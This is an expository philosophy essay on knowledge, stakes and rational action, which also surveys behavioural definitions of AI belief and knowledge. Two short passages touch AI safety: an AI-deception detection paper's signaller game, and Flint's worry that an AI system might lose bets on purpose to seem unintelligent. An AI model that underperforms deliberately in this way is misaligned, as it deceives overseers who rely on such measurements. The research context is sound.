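Hawthorne and Stanley accept the link between knowledge and rational action, but think Fantl and McGrath explain it backwards. In their view, it would be irrational for a lottery player to sell his ticket for a cent because he doesn't know he will lose, not the other way around.

They also object that the condition can separate knowledge of two facts from knowledge of both together. Their example involves fines, and we can fill in the figures. Suppose a shortcut is worth £19 to the courier, and there may be two £10 tolls on it. She has a credence of 0.9 in each toll and 0.8 in both. Her expected payment is

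- £18 in fact;
- about £18.89 on the supposition that a particular one of the tolls is in force; and
- £20 on the supposition that both are.

She should therefore take the shortcut as things stand, and also if she supposes that either toll is charged, but not if she supposes that both are. If a credence of 0.8 is enough for belief, Fantl and McGrath's condition allows her to know that each toll is charged but not that both are, even if she correctly deduces the claim about both from the claims about each.

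Hawthorne and Stanley avoid this result by giving everything an agent knows a probability of 1. They mean epistemic probability, which depends on the agent's total knowledge, not on how sure she feels. If P has probability 1, supposing P is true changes nothing, so Fantl and McGrath's condition follows. But then an agent who knows P should bet on it at any odds. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that she stops knowing P when the stakes are high. They admit that this reply doesn't help with a small bet at terrible odds, such as three dollars against a million-millionth of a penny.

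Weatherson (2011), in *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, argues that the odds matter rather than the stakes as such. Suppose the courier can choose one of two free bets, one that pays a pound if the bridge is closed and one that pays a pound if seven plus five is twelve. Given that the bridge is closed, the bets are equally good. But if she is even slightly less sure about the bridge than about the sum, she should choose the bet on the sum. By Fantl and McGrath's condition, she then doesn't know that the bridge is closed, even though she has only a pound to win and nothing to lose.

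Knowledge that depends on an agent's situation in this way can also be gained or lost when the situation changes. Two couriers read the same accurate notice that a bridge is closed, one carrying books and the other urgent medicine. If they swap parcels, which of them knows about the closure may change too. Stephen Grimm, in *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides* (2015), calls this the stability problem, and adds the problem of whose stakes count. If the courier with the medicine asks the one with the books whether he knows that the bridge is closed, it isn't obvious whose parcel matters. Grimm thinks the two problems have much the same solution, but an observer would still have to learn about the parcels before judging what the couriers know.

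### Do high stakes take away belief?

Stakes could affect knowledge simply by affecting belief. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, develops this idea with a definition of belief. Roughly, S believes P if and only if, for any options A and B that are live for her,

S prefers A to B ⇔ S prefers A to B on the supposition that P

Suppose the courier's credence that the bridge is closed is 0.9, and her only live options, meaning the ones she takes seriously, are riding on and turning off. She prefers to turn off whether or not she supposes that the bridge is closed, so she believes that it is. Then she remembers that she can phone the depot, which takes one minute. Given the figures used earlier, the call is worth two minutes to her, so she prefers to make it. But if she supposes that the bridge is closed, she prefers not to call. She has therefore stopped believing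 that it is closed, and so doesn't know it, although her evidence and credence haven't changed.

This definition is less demanding than Morris's. The courier can believe that the bridge is closed without being willing to bet her house on it, as long as nobody offers her the bet. But this definition needs a further condition, such as a credence above one half, because otherwise she would believe both P and its negation whenever neither affected her choices.

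Suppose a reckless traveller who must get to Foxboro boards on the stranger's word. He is certain that the train stops there, so he believes it. Weatherson can say that the belief is unjustified because the traveller is more confident than his evidence allows. This is an ordinary fault, and explaining it requires no special rule about stakes. A muddled traveller is a harder case. His credence is a reasonable 0.98, but he gets the calculation wrong and so prefers to board without asking. Because of this error, the definition counts him as believing that the train stops in Foxboro.

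Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, says it was a mistake to work out beliefs from the outputs of deliberation. The thinker's inputs matter instead, and they can differ greatly from the outputs if the thinker isn't perfectly rational. Defining belief by the inputs is more accurate but less useful to an observer, who usually sees only the outputs.

Fantl and McGrath have another reason for thinking that belief isn't the whole explanation. If Sue tells her father she wasn't sure he would turn on the air conditioner, he won't take back his complaint, because he thinks she had good enough evidence to be sure. To defend herself, she would have to challenge the evidence, perhaps by reminding him that he sometimes forgets.

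### A surgeon who checks the notes

Jessica Brown gave the best-known counterexample to the claim that knowing P entitles an agent to act on it. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. Before the operation, a student sees the surgeon reading the patient's notes and asks a nurse whether she knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster.

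A defender of pragmatic encroachment can say that the nurse is wrong, and that the surgeon doesn't know until she has checked. But if doubt is what justifies the check, the defender must also accept the unwelcome conclusion that almost no surgeon knows which kidney to remove before she looks at the notes, however good her memory. Suppose a surgeon would confuse the kidneys only once in 10,000 operations, and a check takes a minute. Checking every time would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, for each disaster it prevents, which is still clearly worthwhile.

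But the surgeon may have other reasons for checking. Hospitals need a rule that everyone follows, partly because surgeons can't always tell when their memories have failed. If breaking the rule is bad in itself, she should prefer to check even supposing that the left kidney is the diseased one. She then meets Fantl and McGrath's condition, so she may know that it is. This is a good reply for a hospital with such a rule, but the nurse's answer gives a different reason for checking, and that answer would sound just as sensible in a hospital without the rule.

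Hawthorne and Stanley suggest separating the act from the character it reveals. A surgeon who operates without checking when she knows will probably also do so when she only seems to know, and we may criticise that habit even if she did nothing wrong today. They say something similar about a man who knows he turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious and wants to go back. In their view he shouldn't, although he would have an excuse. That seems right for the coffee pot but much less convincing for the surgeon, because we expect her to check rather than just excuse her for checking.

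In *Knowledge and practical reason*, Brown argues that our reactions to such cases may concern the agent, her character, her beliefs, her reasoning or her action, and that we can't easily tell which. This weakens both the surgeon case as a counterexample to the principle and the yam and air conditioner cases as evidence for it.

### Acting without knowing

Suppose a driver reaches a fork on the way to a restaurant. She has no map or phone, and she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the restaurant is to the left. She should obviously go left, although she doesn't know the restaurant is there. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that we make such decisions all the time, choosing an option with a reasonable chance of success and little downside, and he concludes that knowledge can't be the norm of action.

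Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver may go left, but her reason should be something she knows, not that the restaurant is on the left. She could go left because the restaurant is more likely to be there, or because three of the five people she asked pointed that way. Children and animals with no concept of probability can also act on the second kind of reason.

The difference between these reasons sometimes affects what people do. Someone who thinks rain is likely may take an umbrella on her walk, while someone who believes it will rain may stay at home. At the fork, however, a driver would turn left for either reason. An observer can infer that a sensible driver who turns left knows something that favours going left, but not that she knows where the restaurant is.

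Some agents don't seem to have a suitable piece of knowledge. A woman with a credence of 0.4 in rain grabs her umbrella as she rushes out, with no time to work out whether that figure fits her evidence. Hawthorne and Stanley say she breaks the norm for an understandable reason. *Must we act only on what we know?* (Littlejohn 2009) argues that an agent may treat something as a reason even if she doesn't know it. This view fits the woman and the assistant with the broken timer better, since neither seems to have done anything that needs an excuse.

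### What people say when the stakes change

Pragmatic encroachment is partly a claim about the ordinary concept of knowledge, so researchers have tested whether ordinary people apply the word "know" differently when more is at stake. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports that studies rarely find an effect of stakes when they describe a person's evidence and ask whether he knows, but consistently find one when they ask how much evidence he would need in order to know.

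In an experiment that Ángel Pinillos published in 2012, participants read about a student who had finished a two-page paper and had a dictionary to check it with. In one version the paper was a rough draft and typos didn't matter, while in the other a typo could keep him from getting a grade he badly needed. Participants said how many times he would have to proofread the paper before he knew there were no typos. The median answer was two with low stakes and five with high stakes.

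Participants may have answered how often he ought to proofread instead of how many readings he needs before he knows, so this result may be weaker support for pragmatic encroachment than it looks. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found a similar effect when they replaced "knows" with verbs such as "hopes", even though hoping doesn't require five readings. Pinillos and Shawn Simpson then asked participants about both verbs one after the other. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Advances in Experimental Epistemology*, the average answers were in the high threes for "knows" and between about 1.5 and 2 for "hopes". So participants pay attention to the verb when they see both, but that doesn't establish that the stakes changed their answers by changing what counts as knowledge.

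Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) found better evidence on this point. Some participants said that a person could never know, however often he checked, and the stakes affected how many said so. "Never" is hard to read as advice about how often to proofread. They also found that the amount of evidence people asked for rose gradually with the stakes, but they found no such gradual effect when they held the evidence fixed.

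The largest study with fixed evidence is *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2019), which tested 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, in 14 languages. Participants read versions of a story about Bob, who is driving home on a Friday with a cheque. The queues at the bank are long, and he considers coming back on Saturday. In one version nothing important depends on depositing the cheque, and in the other a great deal does. The paper reports that the stakes made no difference to knowledge attributions at any site. Participants did notice that the stakes differed, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

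This is strong evidence that people who judge a stranger in a story, with his evidence fixed, don't usually deny that he knows something just because he has more to lose. It therefore undermines arguments that start from such cases. But in *Arguing for shifty epistemology* (2012), Fantl and McGrath distinguish those arguments from ones that start from general principles, and their own main argument is of the second type. If people think that Bob knows at high stakes and also that he should go in and check, they disagree with the principle as well. Researchers can't establish that by asking only whether he knows.

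Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, had participants consider a claim to know something and then told them that the practical situation had changed. They found that people withdraw such claims when more comes to depend on them. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, replicated the finding and found that higher stakes also led more people to withdraw claims about what someone else knew. So people's reluctance to vouch for themselves can't fully explain the effect.

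Pragmatic encroachment doesn't quite predict that people will withdraw a claim to know something when the stakes rise. On that view, a person who made the claim when little was at stake may have been right at the time, so he should now say, "I knew then, but I don't now." Withdrawing the claim fits better with the idea that he now holds his earlier self to a stricter standard, or that he has become less confident. Together, the experiments suggest that stakes influence how people talk about knowledge when they decide how much evidence is enough or whether to stand by a claim. They don't establish that stakes are part of what "know" means.

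### A rule for action and a sign of knowledge

Knowing P can't be defined as being rational in acting as if P, because an agent can be rational in doing so when P is false. A courier who reads an outdated notice that a bridge is closed may be rational in acting as if it is closed, even though it has reopened. This doesn't count against Fantl and McGrath's view, since they offer only a necessary condition for knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley offer a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, but the epistemic probabilities in their theory depend on what the agent knows. An observer would therefore need to know what the agent knows before using those probabilities to decide what she may rely on.

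The principle works better as a norm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, such a norm usually states when an agent is permitted to do something, and some philosophers add that knowledge is sufficient for permission. "Don't rely on what you don't know" is good advice about lottery tickets and strangers at stations. But it isn't exact, since the surgeon should check something she seems to know, and the woman with the umbrella needs no excuse. An agent can also break a norm, so even an exact one wouldn't let an observer infer her knowledge directly from her actions.

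What a courier relies on can still be evidence of what she knows, and the strength of that evidence depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that when little is at stake, 95% of couriers who know the bridge is closed turn off without phoning the depot, as do 90% of those who only suspect it. Turning off without phoning is then only about 1.06 times as probable among those who know. If the parcel contains urgent medicine, the figures might fall to 40% and 5%, making the same behaviour eight times as probable among those who know. But couriers convinced by a jammed sign would skip the call just as often as those who know, so the behaviour would still not distinguish between these two groups.

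Phoning is much weaker evidence of ignorance than not phoning is of knowledge. With the medicine on board, 60% of those who know would phone, compared with 95% of those who only suspect. Nearly all surgeons check the notes whether or not they remember, so reading them is hardly any evidence of ignorance.

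## How have AI researchers defined knowledge by what an agent would do?

A courier who skips a phone call can tell us afterwards whether she knew that the bridge was closed, but many programs can't answer such a question, and others may answer it wrongly. AI researchers have therefore proposed definitions of belief and knowledge that refer only to what a system does and what it would or could do in other circumstances. In principle, these definitions apply even to a program whose inner workings nobody understands, but most of the difficulty in using them comes from specifying what the program "would" or "could" do.

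### Acting as if it had observed the fact

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wanted to detect when one program deceives another. A deceived agent has a false belief, so they needed to say what a program believes. By the definition they use, an agent believes P if

1. it acts as though it had observed that P is true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that P is false.

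Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can see which it is, but its opponent, the target, can't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and then attacks or spares the signaller. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or spares a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the target spares it.

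If the target attacks only signallers that retreat, a weak signaller gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it bluffs. A strong signaller defends anyway. Since every signaller defends, seeing a defence leaves the target's credence that the signaller is strong at 0.9. The target expects 0.9 from sparing and 0.1 from attacking, so it spares the signaller.

Now suppose the signaller is weak, but the target spares it. The target would also have spared the signaller if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So by the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. This seems right, and we can work it out from the payoffs without looking inside the target.

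But the argument doesn't depend on the figure of 0.9. If the target's credence that the signaller is strong is p, sparing the signaller has an expected payoff of p and attacking has an expected payoff of 1 − p. The target therefore spares the signaller whenever p is above 1/2, and so meets both conditions for believing that the signaller is strong, whether its credence is 0.51 or 0.99. Below 1/2, the target attacks and so believes that the signaller is weak, which means it can be undecided only when p is exactly 1/2.

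With other payoffs, an agent can even believe something it thinks is improbable. If the courier would lose 60 minutes at a closed bridge and save 20 at an open one, she turns off when her credence in a closure is 0.3. She would also have turned off if she had observed that the bridge was closed, and would have ridden on if she had observed that it was open. So by this definition she believes the bridge is closed, although she thinks it is probably open.

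The target can have an open mind if it has a third option. Suppose it can send a scout, who always finds out the signaller's type, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.05. Scouting then gives it 0.95, so a target with a credence of 0.9 that the signaller is strong sends the scout. It wouldn't have done this if it had observed the signaller's type, so it now believes neither that the signaller is strong nor that it is weak. To believe that the signaller is strong, it needs a credence above 0.95. As with Weatherson's definition, a new option can change an agent's beliefs even if its evidence stays the same.

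The second condition resembles sensitivity but is much weaker. Sensitivity is about what would happen if P were false, while this condition is about what would happen if the agent observed that P was false. In nine games out of ten, the signaller is strong and the target's belief is true. But a weak signaller would have defended too, and the target would have believed the same thing. So the target's belief is true but isn't knowledge, and Sahbane and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

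The target never observes the signaller's type, so we also have to work out how it would respond if it did. This is easy in the war game, because the target always maximises its expected payoff. But a trained program may have no input for this information. Someone would have to add one and retrain the program, which might change it in other ways.

### Having the option to respond to a fact

The courier who knows about the closure but also loves the river road would turn off regardless of what she observed, so this definition doesn't count her as believing that the bridge is closed. Scott Garrabrant's *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018) offers a way to avoid this problem by considering what an agent could do instead of what it does.

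A fact, in this proposal, assigns a value to each situation, such as "closed" or "open". For each value, pick any policy that the agent has available. We can combine these into a conditional policy of the form "if the bridge is closed, follow this one; if it is open, follow that one". The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy that we can make in this way is also available to it. In symbols, write φ(e) for the value of the fact in situation e, and c(f) for the policy we picked for value f. The conditional policy is then:

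in situation e, do whatever c(φ(e)) does in e.

This defines knowing whether the bridge is closed. With two situations and two actions, there are only four policies:

| Policy | If the bridge is closed | If the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn | Turn off | Turn off |
| Always ride | Ride on | Ride on |
| Sensible | Turn off | Ride on |
| Perverse | Ride on | Turn off |

A courier with no information about the bridge can always turn or always ride. Combining these two policies gives the sensible one, which she can follow only by luck, so she doesn't know whether the bridge is closed. A courier who has seen a working sign can follow all four policies, and any combination of them is one of the four, so she knows. She still knows even if she loves the river road and always turns off, because she could have done otherwise.

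The definition is stricter than it looks, because an agent can lose knowledge by committing itself not to follow a policy. Garrabrant notices this and finds it weird. Suppose the courier has sworn never to follow the perverse policy of riding up to a closed bridge and turning away from an open one. That policy combines "always ride" when the bridge is closed with "always turn" when it is open. Since she can't follow this combination, under the definition she no longer knows whether the bridge is closed. A robot with a sensor connected to its steering, and a switch that reverses the connection, has only the sensible and perverse policies. In either switch position, whether it turns depends entirely on whether the bridge is closed, but it doesn't know whether the bridge is closed, because it can't ignore the bridge's state.

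If an agent's only limitation is what it can distinguish, the proposal agrees with the computer scientists' definition. John Wentworth describes such an agent in a comment on Alex Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). A medieval smith would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them the same, which we can regard as another constraint on his choices, like a budget. If this is his only limitation, he can follow any policy that treats alike the situations he can't distinguish.

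- If his local state settles which kind of iron he has, any conditional policy based on the kind of iron also depends only on his local state, so it is available and he knows the kind.
- If it doesn't, two situations look the same to him but contain different kinds. "If it is the first kind, heat it; if it is the second, cool it" requires different actions in the two, so it isn't available and he doesn't know.

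Garrabrant also describes several kinds of partial knowledge. An agent may have to act before it can learn a fact, like a courier who has to phone the depot. She can follow any conditional policy that starts with the call. Another agent has to respond to a number from 1 to 4, and has time to work out either whether it is odd or whether it is above 2, but not both. It can't follow the policy "if the number is odd, do what suits its size; if it is even, press the red button", because for an odd number it would have to work out both. It therefore doesn't know whether the number is odd. An agent that could work out only whether the number is odd would know this. If that agent were also given the option of working out the number's size instead, it would no longer know whether the number is odd, even though it would keep all its original options.

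#### Knowing its own action

An agent with a real choice can't know its own action, by this definition. Suppose the courier can always turn or always ride, and take the fact to be which of the two she does. If she knew this fact, the following policy would be available to her:

if I turn off, ride on; if I ride on, turn off.

She doesn't follow the policy in any situation, since she would have to do what she isn't doing. The policy is therefore unavailable, so she doesn't know which action she takes.

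Garrabrant links this to the intuition that if you know what you will do, you have already decided. But a courier who has decided to turn off, and could still change her mind, seems to know where she is going. We could say that deciding removes some of her options, just as *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats an agent that has made a commitment as having fewer options. If her decision leaves her with only one policy, though, she counts as knowing far too much.

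Under this definition, an agent with only one policy knows everything. Any conditional policy we make for it uses that same policy whatever the fact turns out to be, so it is the policy the agent already has. For example, a cart that can only roll forward on rails counts as knowing whether the bridge is closed and who will win the next election.

A commenter suggests counting only knowledge that the agent could demonstrate. For any two values of the fact, the agent must have some policy under which it acts differently in a situation with the first value than in one with the second. The cart no longer counts as knowing anything, because it does the same thing in every situation.

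This repair isn't enough. A thermostat also has only one policy, which is to heat the room when it is cold, so it still meets the original condition automatically. It passes the new test for whether the room is cold, but also for whether it is raining in Lima, because it acts differently when the room is cold and Lima is rainy than when the room is warm and Lima is dry. A better repair is to require that the agent be able to do each of two things regardless of the situation, which Garrabrant already assumes in most of his examples. The thermostat then doesn't know whether it is raining in Lima, or even whether the room is cold, because it can't ignore the temperature.

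#### What "could" means

Garrabrant admits he is confused about the word "could", and this is the most serious problem with the proposal. A thief stands in front of a safe with a thousand possible combinations. She can physically dial any of them, including the right one. If that made "dial the right combination" an available policy, she would count as knowing the combination. That policy is unavailable to her because she doesn't know the combination. An observer would therefore have to work out what she knows before listing her policies, so he couldn't use the list to find out what she knows.

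He can avoid the circle by experimenting, for example by paying the courier to follow each of the four policies for a month. If she succeeds every time, he has good evidence that all four are available to her, however "could" is defined. If she fails, she may not have known about the bridge or may not have wanted the money. The new courier who copies an experienced colleague can succeed at all four policies by copying the colleague, doing the opposite or ignoring him, so she counts as knowing whether the bridge is closed even if she has never thought about it.

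### Moving the agent without warning

Flint's own proposal starts from the surprising observation that knowledge makes an agent less flexible. For example, a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power to transmit only once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the satellite may be in any of ten positions, and that before the computer starts to scan the sky, it has a 0.9 chance of eventually succeeding wherever the satellite is. By the time it is ready to transmit, it has settled on position 4. Its chance of success is now 1 if the satellite is there and 0 otherwise. Its average chance over the ten positions has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, although its chance for the satellite's actual position has risen from 0.9 to 1.

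Flint turns this into a test. An agent spends some time in one environment, then is suddenly "kidnapped" and put in another. The tester compares how well it does there with how well it would have done if it had been there from the start, and repeats this with many similar environments. The more the agent's performance systematically suffers from the move, the more it had learned about the first environment.

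He applies the test to two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of each turn and plans ahead. The other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects itself slightly. He imagines freezing the world just as each kart enters a right turn and replacing the turn with a left one. The kart with the camera has already begun to steer right and needs a few observations to notice the change, so it takes the turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. The other kart bumps its way round as it would have done anyway. By this test, only the kart with the camera knew anything about the turn.

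The test also does well with the couriers. If a courier who has read an accurate closure notice is moved to a morning when the bridge is open and there was no notice, she still turns off and loses 20 minutes. She would have ridden on if she had started the day there. The courier who turns off out of habit loses nothing by the move, because she turns off either way. The courier at the jammed sign also loses nothing, because the sign would have misled her on the other morning too. But the test misses the courier who loves the river road, who knows about the closure and still loses nothing by the move.

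Flint designed the test partly to deal with a third kart, which bumps into walls like the second but also records everything from a large set of sensors on a disk. He had earlier considered defining knowledge by mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another. The recording kart knows more about the track than the kart with the camera by that measure, but it knows nothing about the turn by the kidnap test, because it never uses the disk to steer. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a behavioural test. It classes a log of everything an agent did as experience. A lesson from the log, such as which steps reliably book a flight on a certain website, counts as knowledge if another agent can use it.

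A reader replies in the comments on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* that anyone could take out the disk and see that the recordings were accurate. Another suggests asking which agent can use the information. By this standard, the disk contains knowledge about the track for an agent to the extent that the agent can make its behaviour depend on the track by looking at the disk instead of the track. The disk contains no knowledge for the kart, which can't read it, but some for an engineer. It contains less for her than a map would, because she has to spend time working out the shape of the track before she can act on it. This seems better than giving one answer for every agent, though it brings back the problem of what an agent "can" do.

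The kidnap test doesn't check whether the agent was right. Suppose the computer has settled on position 7 when the satellite is in position 4. If we move the satellite to one of the eight remaining positions, the computer's chance of success is 0 instead of 0.9, and if we move it to position 7, its chance is 1 instead of 0.9. On average, its chance is about 0.79 lower, compared with 0.9 lower for a computer that had settled on the right position. By this test, the mistaken computer knows nearly as much as the correct one. We could fix this by also requiring the agent to do well where it was before the move.

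Other errors are harder to fix. A kart that has taken a long series of right turns may have worn its tyres unevenly, and so take a left turn worse than it would on fresh tyres, even if it knows nothing. Conversely, a kart that rebuilds its picture of the track a thousand times a second would recover almost instantly from the swap, even though its picture of the right turn was excellent. The loss depends on both how much information the agent has and how quickly it can replace it. Flint himself considers the definition inadequate, citing a ship that draws an accurate map but sinks before anybody uses it.

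### If a prime number had been composite

Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) considers a program that outputs 1 when we give it 113,327, which is prime. If the program would have output 0 had the number been composite, we might conclude that it knows the number is prime. But the number couldn't have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make such a "logical counterfactual" precise.

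He offers it as one of several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. An observer might also

- put questions to it in some code, and either take its answers at face value or ask which beliefs would explain them;
- assume that it is trying to achieve something, and ask which beliefs would make its choices sensible, as when we infer from a chess program's move that it expects Black to win a certain line; or
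- look at only one part of the computation, or at how it behaves under one condition, such as when the questions are in Spanish.

These methods can give different results for the same program. A chess program's moves suggest beliefs about the game if we assume it is trying to win, but beliefs about how people play if we assume it is trying to pass for a human. Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, and he doubts that there is a unique answer even to what a human "really" believes.

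This suits his purpose, which is to build question-answering systems that are better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. Roughly, one system is better informed than another, from your point of view, if you would still go by the first system's estimate of any quantity after seeing both estimates. To be safe, he compares his system with every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to the other computation. Including a few silly ones does no harm, because they are easy to beat. But an observer who wants to know whether this particular program knows that 113,327 is prime needs a single answer, which a list of everything someone might ascribe to it doesn't provide.

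A critic in the comments objects that we can't tell what an agent believes from its outputs without making assumptions about how rational it is. Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation raised a similar problem, since they fitted more than one combination of beliefs and wants. Christiano's one limit on the observer is that the ascription itself mustn't do the "hard work". For instance, a program might output "hello" for every number. We could interpret "hello" as "this is prime" when the number is prime and as "this is composite" when it isn't. The program would then always be right, but only because we had tested the numbers ourselves. Christiano says he has no exact rule for which ascriptions are reasonable, and this is the main gap in his proposal.

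#### Trying other numbers

An obvious way to avoid the impossible counterfactual is to give the program other numbers, some of which really are composite. The following four programs all output 1 for 113,327:

| How the program works | 113,327 (prime) | 113,321 (13 × 23 × 379) | 113,423 (101 × 1,123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 for every odd number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks for prime factors below 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
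| Tries every possible factor up to the square root | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 1 for 113,327 without checking, and otherwise tries every factor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can expose each program by testing it on a well-chosen composite number, a different one for each. We now ask how often the program outputs 0 when its input is composite, instead of what would have happened if 113,327 had been composite. This also avoids Roush's problem of dividing by zero.

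But someone has to choose the inputs. The second program gets about 96% of the numbers near 113,327 right, because only about 3 or 4% of them are composite with no prime factor below 100. Even a program that always outputs 0 would get about 91% right. Of the numbers for which the second program outputs 1, roughly three in ten are composite. If an observer tests it only on composite numbers with no prime factor below 100, it gets every one wrong. These are the relevant tests for 113,327, which has no prime factor below 100 either, but the observer has to know some arithmetic to see this.

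The fourth program gives the right answer for every number, so trying other inputs doesn't help. It works out every answer except the one for 113,327, which its programmer wrote in. Perhaps the programmer picked that number on a whim and would have written the same line for a composite number. The program's success with other numbers is then no evidence that it knows anything about 113,327, because it uses a different method for them. We need to know how the program produced its output, just as Nozick needed to know how the grandmother formed her belief.

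If we can read the code, we can find out by changing a step in the middle. When the third program divides 113,327 by 7, it gets a remainder of 4. If we make it record 0 instead, it will treat 7 as a factor and output 0. The fourth program never does the division, so there is nothing to change and it still outputs 1. This experiment requires only that a computer make a mistake in division, which is possible, so we don't have to suppose that a prime number is composite.

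The experiment shows that the third program's output depends on the remainders it records. Since it also normally records them correctly, we have good reason to say that it has worked out that 113,327 is prime. In a trained program, we may not be able to find anything that corresponds to a remainder.

A program also doesn't have to do the division to be a good source. It could look up 113,327 in a stored list of primes, much as people remember facts they once worked out or read. Changing a remainder would then have no effect on the program's answer, but deleting the number from the list would. Christiano points out that someone may trust a computation that works out a result but not one that merely contains it, even if both give the same output. To decide whether to trust the list, an observer has to find out how whoever compiled it chose the numbers.

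## Can an agent know something that never affects what it does?

A ship's crew maps an unexplored coast, and the ship sinks on the way home before anyone has used the map. Someone who had boarded the day before would have found an accurate map on the table. But the map never affected where anybody sailed, so by a test based on what an agent does, there was no knowledge of the coast aboard. Flint counts this against his own kidnap test, because moving the ship to another coast would not have made the crew do anything worse when they weren't using the map.

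Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, imagines a ship heading into a storm that will certainly destroy it, though no one on board knows this. He would still say that knowledge is accumulating on the ship. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that knowledge must have some chance of affecting what happens. One reply is that the crew would have steered by their map if the storm had missed them. This reply works because the conditional can be true however certain the storm was.

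Flint has a practical reason to care about unused knowledge. If his robot vacuum cleaner had a sophisticated model of human psychology, he might want to switch it off before it acted on the model. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if someone could work out a lot of psychology from them. So he wants a definition that counts the unused model as knowledge, but not the recordings.

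### Changing what the agent wants

If the courier who loves the river road had wanted only the quickest route, her turn would have depended on the closure. Similarly, if the ship's captain had wanted to anchor in a sheltered bay that night, he would have looked for one on the chart. Perhaps, then, an agent knows whether P only if some goal would have made its actions depend on P.

We have to change the goal after the agent has learned what it knows. A courier who had never cared for the river might have read the notices at the depot more carefully, so if we change her goal too early, we may credit her with information she never had.

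Hilary Putnam described a more extreme case of hidden states in his essay "Brains and Behavior" (1963). His "super-spartans" feel pain as we do, but have trained themselves not to wince or scream. He then imagines people who won't even admit to being in pain. Their pain has no visible effect because they want to hide it, and they would scream if they didn't. Someone who knows where a diamond is, and has resolved never to reveal its location, can hide knowledge in the same way.

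The counterfactual about a super-spartan is true, but an observer may be unable to test it. Offering money for a scream may not weaken the super-spartan's resolve. Flint has the same worry about using bets to measure what an AI system knows, because a system trying to seem unintelligent might lose money on purpose. He would rather examine the system's internals directly.

Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", from his book *Mental Reality* (1994), are harder to deal with. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a great interest in the local weather. They have beliefs and hopes about it, but they lack the physiology to move or speak, or even to be disposed to do so. A weather watcher who believes that rain is coming would do nothing about it, whatever it wanted.

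On Stalnaker's account, which defines belief by dispositions to act, the weather watchers have no beliefs. Strawson concludes instead that such dispositions aren't essential to belief. A merely possible weather watcher is enough to refute a definition, but it is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. An observer could still learn what a courier knows from how the courier behaves, even though he would learn nothing that way about what a weather watcher knows.

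### An examinee who thinks she is guessing

Giving someone a new goal doesn't help reveal what they know if they are already trying to show it. Radford's quiz contestant, whom the encyclopedia calls Albert, was originally a French Canadian named Jean. As Ambardekar describes the case in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean insists that he knows no English history, needs prompting, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right. When he learns that his date for Queen Elizabeth was correct, he says he might have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere." Radford thought that Jean knew the date because he remembered it.

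Whether five out of ten is impressive depends on the questions. An ignorant person would average five on a true-or-false quiz. But if every question asked for a year, and an ignorant person had a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting at least five right would be about 1 in 40 million. Jean's score would then be strong evidence that he had learned something, even if he said he was guessing.

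In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), the draft of their 2013 paper, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked people on a university campus about five such cases. Each participant read one story and said either whether the person in it knew something or whether the person believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

- Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death. In the exam she panics, can't recall it, and writes "1603" as a guess.
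- Ben reads an email about a closed bridge on his route to work and plans a detour. The next morning, absorbed in his music, he drives past the turning and on towards the bridge.
- Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes do as well as her other students, and says so, but treats them as less intelligent.
- Jamie has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in taps. When her friend turns on a tap, she shouts at her to stop.
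- Tim has overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair, and angrily dismisses it.

| Person | Participants who said the person knew | Participants who said the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie | 83% | 30% |
| Tim | 87% | 67% |

Ben behaves exactly like someone who has never heard of the closure, yet 20 of 30 participants said he knew about it. The gap between knowledge and belief was small enough to be due to chance in his case and in Tim's, but not in the other three cases.

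Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Ben has the capacity to remember that the bridge is closed, but that morning he doesn't tend to use the information. If this is right, someone who observes only what people usually do will be better at identifying their beliefs than their knowledge.

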